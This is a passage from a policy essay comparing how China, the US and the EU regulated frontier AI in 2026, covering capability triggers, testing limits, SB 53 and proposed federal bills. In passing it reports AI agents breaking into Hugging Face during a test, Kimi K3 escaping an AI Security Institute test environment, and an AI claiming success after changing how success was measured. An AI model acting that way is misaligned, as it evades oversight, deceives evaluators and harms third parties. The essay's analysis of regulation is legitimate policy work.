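The tone of Chinese discussion of loss of control changed markedly between late 2025 and November 2026. In late 2025, according to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, but also that some readers take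 it as the journal's own view. The article did not call for a slowdown.

The framework is not binding. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. In another version of the interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen describes releasing three versions in three years as governance by "small, quick steps". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that the previous version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

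That has yet to happen for loss of control. By early December 2026, about 27 months after the first framework, China still had no enforceable duty. That is more than six doublings at METR's pace. Counting from 2024 is harsh, because the risk was still speculative then. If the count starts with the July 2026 break-in, the delay had lasted only five months.

Limited testing may hinder Chinese regulators more than any lack of concern. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says that China still lacks routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Without such tests, regulators could order developers to keep models under control but couldn't tell which developers had complied.

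### How governments responded to Mythos

A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital fix them or a criminal exploit them. Although no regulator had ordered it to, Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos to selected users to give defenders some time before attackers got anything similar.

The United States responded within two months. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme to test powerful models before release. According to Asia Society, national security agencies and CAISI develop a benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores high enough is a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to give agencies up to 30 days of access for testing before release. The benchmark is classified because a published threshold could reveal what the government can do in cyberspace.

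An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. According to Sheehan, Trump cancelled its signing hours beforehand, telling reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, and approved the shorter version two weeks later. The longer period could make a substantial difference if agencies used it to fix weaknesses as well as to study the model. If defenders repaired a hypothetical 2% of the remaining flaws each day, about 55% would be left after 30 days and 16% after 90. However, the order doesn't require developers to wait while anyone makes repairs.

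The order has more serious problems than its length. Developers can decline to take part, the benchmark covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control, and secrecy makes it hard for outside researchers to point out a badly placed threshold. Still, some people in industry and politics fear that even a voluntary review will turn into licensing.

The Commerce Department also used existing export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using another Anthropic model, Fable 5, out of concern that foreign adversaries could get around its safeguards. Like Italy's order against ChatGPT, this avoided the wait for new legislation, but it suited the risk poorly. The ban restricted access by nationality, so it blocked a hospital in Munich but not an American criminal. Asia Society thinks the ban may have encouraged other countries to consider Chinese open models, which the American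 government can't switch off.

Of the three, only the EU already had a binding duty that covered a model like Mythos. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice includes cyberattacks among the risks to assess.

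However, the duty was not yet enforceable in April. The AI Office could ask Anthropic questions but couldn't compel answers, and it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, a little under four months after the announcement. Even then, a developer that at first supplied only American customers could argue that it hadn't placed its model on the EU market, although a European company would be just as exposed to an attack.

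China's response was slower and less direct. In July its authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) mentions concerns about data leaks and hallucinations. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Framework 3.0, released the next day, has a section on AI-driven attacks and the danger that defences will fall behind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found that Chinese experts still focused mostly on chips, filing requirements, companion apps and copyright.

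China couldn't have done much to regulate Mythos, since Anthropic built it in the United States. At a summit in September, the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about "super intelligence" and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but they did not agree to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). After another meeting in November, Trump said that they would set up "joint guardrails" but didn't explain what these would be.

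### When regulators can't wait for the next case

Case-by-case rulemaking works if the first case does limited damage and officials can use it to prevent the second. With frontier models, these conditions can fail in at least three ways.

The release of a single AI model can create the whole risk at once. China's regulators watched face-swapping apps for years before writing a precise rule, and the delay harmed some people's privacy or reputations. If a developer released a model that any criminal could use to break into water systems, the first harm regulators saw might be a wave of attacks. A rule written in response would come too late for most of the victims, even at China's pace.

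The second problem is that a model can do harm before it is released, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A model that helps design its successor may matter most while only its developer has it. China's measures exempt systems that the public can't use, the AI Act probably excludes some internal models, and the American order concerns testing before release. A regulator with only these rules may not know which models exist.

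Third, nobody can recall open weights. Framework 3.0 notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. Moonshot's Kimi models show why the days before publication matter so much. In August the Chinese company's Kimi K3 got around a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous version had scored 33%.

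Moonshot's precaution had some effect, but it was small compared with the gain in ability. The company published the weights on 4 November, so regulators can no longer reverse the other 48 points of that gain.

Keeping weights closed also has drawbacks. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful. According to a summary by AI Safety in China, two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a middle course. They think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in ability could change this. They would set up a permanent assessment centre and sort models into three levels by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. Only the highest level would include models that could pose a serious threat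 if misused.

### How a capability trigger works

The scholars' top level is close to a capability trigger. In a full version, lawmakers name a dangerous ability in advance and the duties that go with it. A regulator specifies a test and a threshold, and the developer or an outside evaluator tests each new model, ideally during training as well as before release. If a model reaches the threshold and somebody confirms the result, the duties start, such as securing the weights, limiting who can use the model or holding back its release. When better tests become available, the regulator changes the threshold without returning to the legislature.

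Companies already do something like this voluntarily. Google DeepMind (2025) defines "critical capability levels", and when a model reaches one, the company won't release it to outside users until it has reviewed evidence that the risk has been made manageable. For the levels that concern AI research, the company also requires this review for large internal deployments, which would cover some of the models that release-based laws miss. But Google DeepMind sets the levels, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

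*当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay from China's *Economic Observer*, proposes a public framework for AI that improves itself, with five levels that match duties to how much of the research AI does. It argues that the usual approach of strengthening safeguards as a risk grows works only if the risk grows slowly enough for people to see it.

| Level | What the AI does | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps researchers with ordinary tasks | None |
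| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Improves itself without human help | No unsupervised development, and international evaluation of every experiment |

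Regulators may have more time to react than the essay suggests. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, argues that however quickly AI writes code, a large training run still takes months, and new chips and data centres take years. If so, a regulator might have a few months between levels, which is enough time to apply an existing duty but not to write a new one.

### How triggers fail

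A trigger needs a reliable test, and the tests for some risks are still poor. The Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, which means that regulators don't yet have a reliable method ready to use. Models can also interfere with their own tests. Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University, told The Paper that in experiments on self-improvement, an AI sometimes reported success after changing how success was measured.

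Even a fairly good test will fail often enough to matter. If a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and five developers each build one, there is a 67% chance that at least one will get through (1 − 0.8⁵). If that model is a chatbot, the regulator might discover the mistake and order a fix, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

Regulators can also put the threshold in the wrong place. Computing power is easy to measure before training starts, but a fixed threshold will miss smaller models as they catch up with the largest ones. An interviewee in AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside* goes further and argues that smaller models pose the greater security risk. This seems too strong as a general claim, since new abilities have usually appeared first in the largest models.

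Testing every model for dangerous abilities instead would produce mostly false alarms. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to figures in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. If ten of those were dangerous, a test that caught 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 58, of which only nine would be dangerous. Officials would waste most of their effort on safe models, and companies would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. It makes more sense to use size as a first filter, let the regulator add smaller models that look worrying, and run the expensive tests only on the resulting group.

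Slow decisions are the third way a trigger can fail. If a minister has to approve each use, companies will lobby the minister, and they will lobby hardest over the most valuable models. Trump's cancelled signing shows how late such pressure can succeed. A duty that starts automatically when a test gives a certain result is harder to stop, though developers would need a quick appeal in case the test was wrong. Somebody must also have a reason to report the result promptly, because outsiders often see only what a developer chooses to show them.

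### Laws and proposals in the United States

The most relevant American law already in force is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which neither the American order nor China's measures require. Fines go up to $1 million (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*).

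SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. California can punish a company that doesn't publish a safety plan or breaks its own plan, but it can't stop the release of a model because the plan is weak. A fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and an even smaller share for the leading developers. The law does give the state a way to learn from experience, since a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered.

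Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by early December.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Distinctive feature |
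|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force but voluntary | Government testing up to 30 days before release, for cyber risks |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries on internal models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Proposed | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
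| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's plan | Proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

The MONITOR Act deals most directly with dangerous releases, including those of open weights, because the developer would need permission first. Approval before release does less about a model that stays inside the company. The SAFE AI Act does more about internal models, since evaluators could see them and the government could limit the pace of development. Its liability rule would also make developers pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face in July. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, or about four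 doublings later. The FRONTIER Act would give officials a power to block without binding standards for using it, so companies could find the officials' decisions hard to predict.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes the only measure in the table aimed directly at AI that helps to build its successor. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it for that purpose. At METR's pace, that is between half and seven-tenths of a doubling, so the wait would be short even for this technology. The plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

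### Objections

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that already lead a market often welcome rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, and in September the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Chinese state media made a different accusation of self-interest, dismissing the same call as a "Cold War playbook".

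Who has to obey a rule is better evidence of capture than who proposed it. SB 53's revenue threshold spares small firms from most of its duties, and a waiting period that applies only to much stronger models would affect the leading companies first. An approval system like the MONITOR Act's needs more care, because if each application took a year and cost millions, a new company might never release anything, and established companies would have a strong incentive to defend the procedure.

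Critics also doubt that short delays achieve much. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because rivals keep working and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue.

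The estimate is for one company's voluntary delay. A compulsory wait for every leading American developer could achieve more, though Chinese companies would not have to observe it. A wait also gives evaluators time to test a model, and it would be close to worthless if nobody tested anything. Sixty days may be long enough for evaluators to find that a model sabotages its tests, which would be valuable even if the wait postponed nothing.

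### The incrementalists' reply

Supporters of narrow rules can accept most of this and still object to a broad new law. A regulator with sweeping powers and no tested tools might block the wrong models or, more likely, block none. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because the standards were not finished. Wang Zhiwei's remark about missing tests suggests that China would have the same problem if it passed a comprehensive law on loss of control now. The CAC's 90% test works as a condition for release partly because officials and companies had already spent years on filings and labels.

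They can also point out that a rule for frontier models is itself narrow. SB 53 applies only to a few companies and to catastrophic risks, and the June order covers a single type of risk. A government could make the order's cyber tests compulsory, learn how to run them and then add tests for biological weapons, much as China reused its registry. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because a tester can check objectively whether the model broke into the test network.

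This is a good argument about how much a rule should cover, but it doesn't settle when the rule should take effect. China's first steps carried little risk because the harms of recommendation algorithms were already visible and mostly survivable. For frontier models, the first binding step has to come before the first disaster, and the government needs the power to take the second step without another law. The June order meets neither requirement because it is voluntary and limited to cyber risks.

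Some requirements can also take effect before good tests exist. A developer can report a break-in, tell the regulator which models it uses internally and let evaluators examine them without an agreed pass mark. These duties would give officials the cases from which to build a test, including near misses like the one at Hugging Face. But a rule that blocks models likely to escape human control has to wait until somebody can measure that likelihood.
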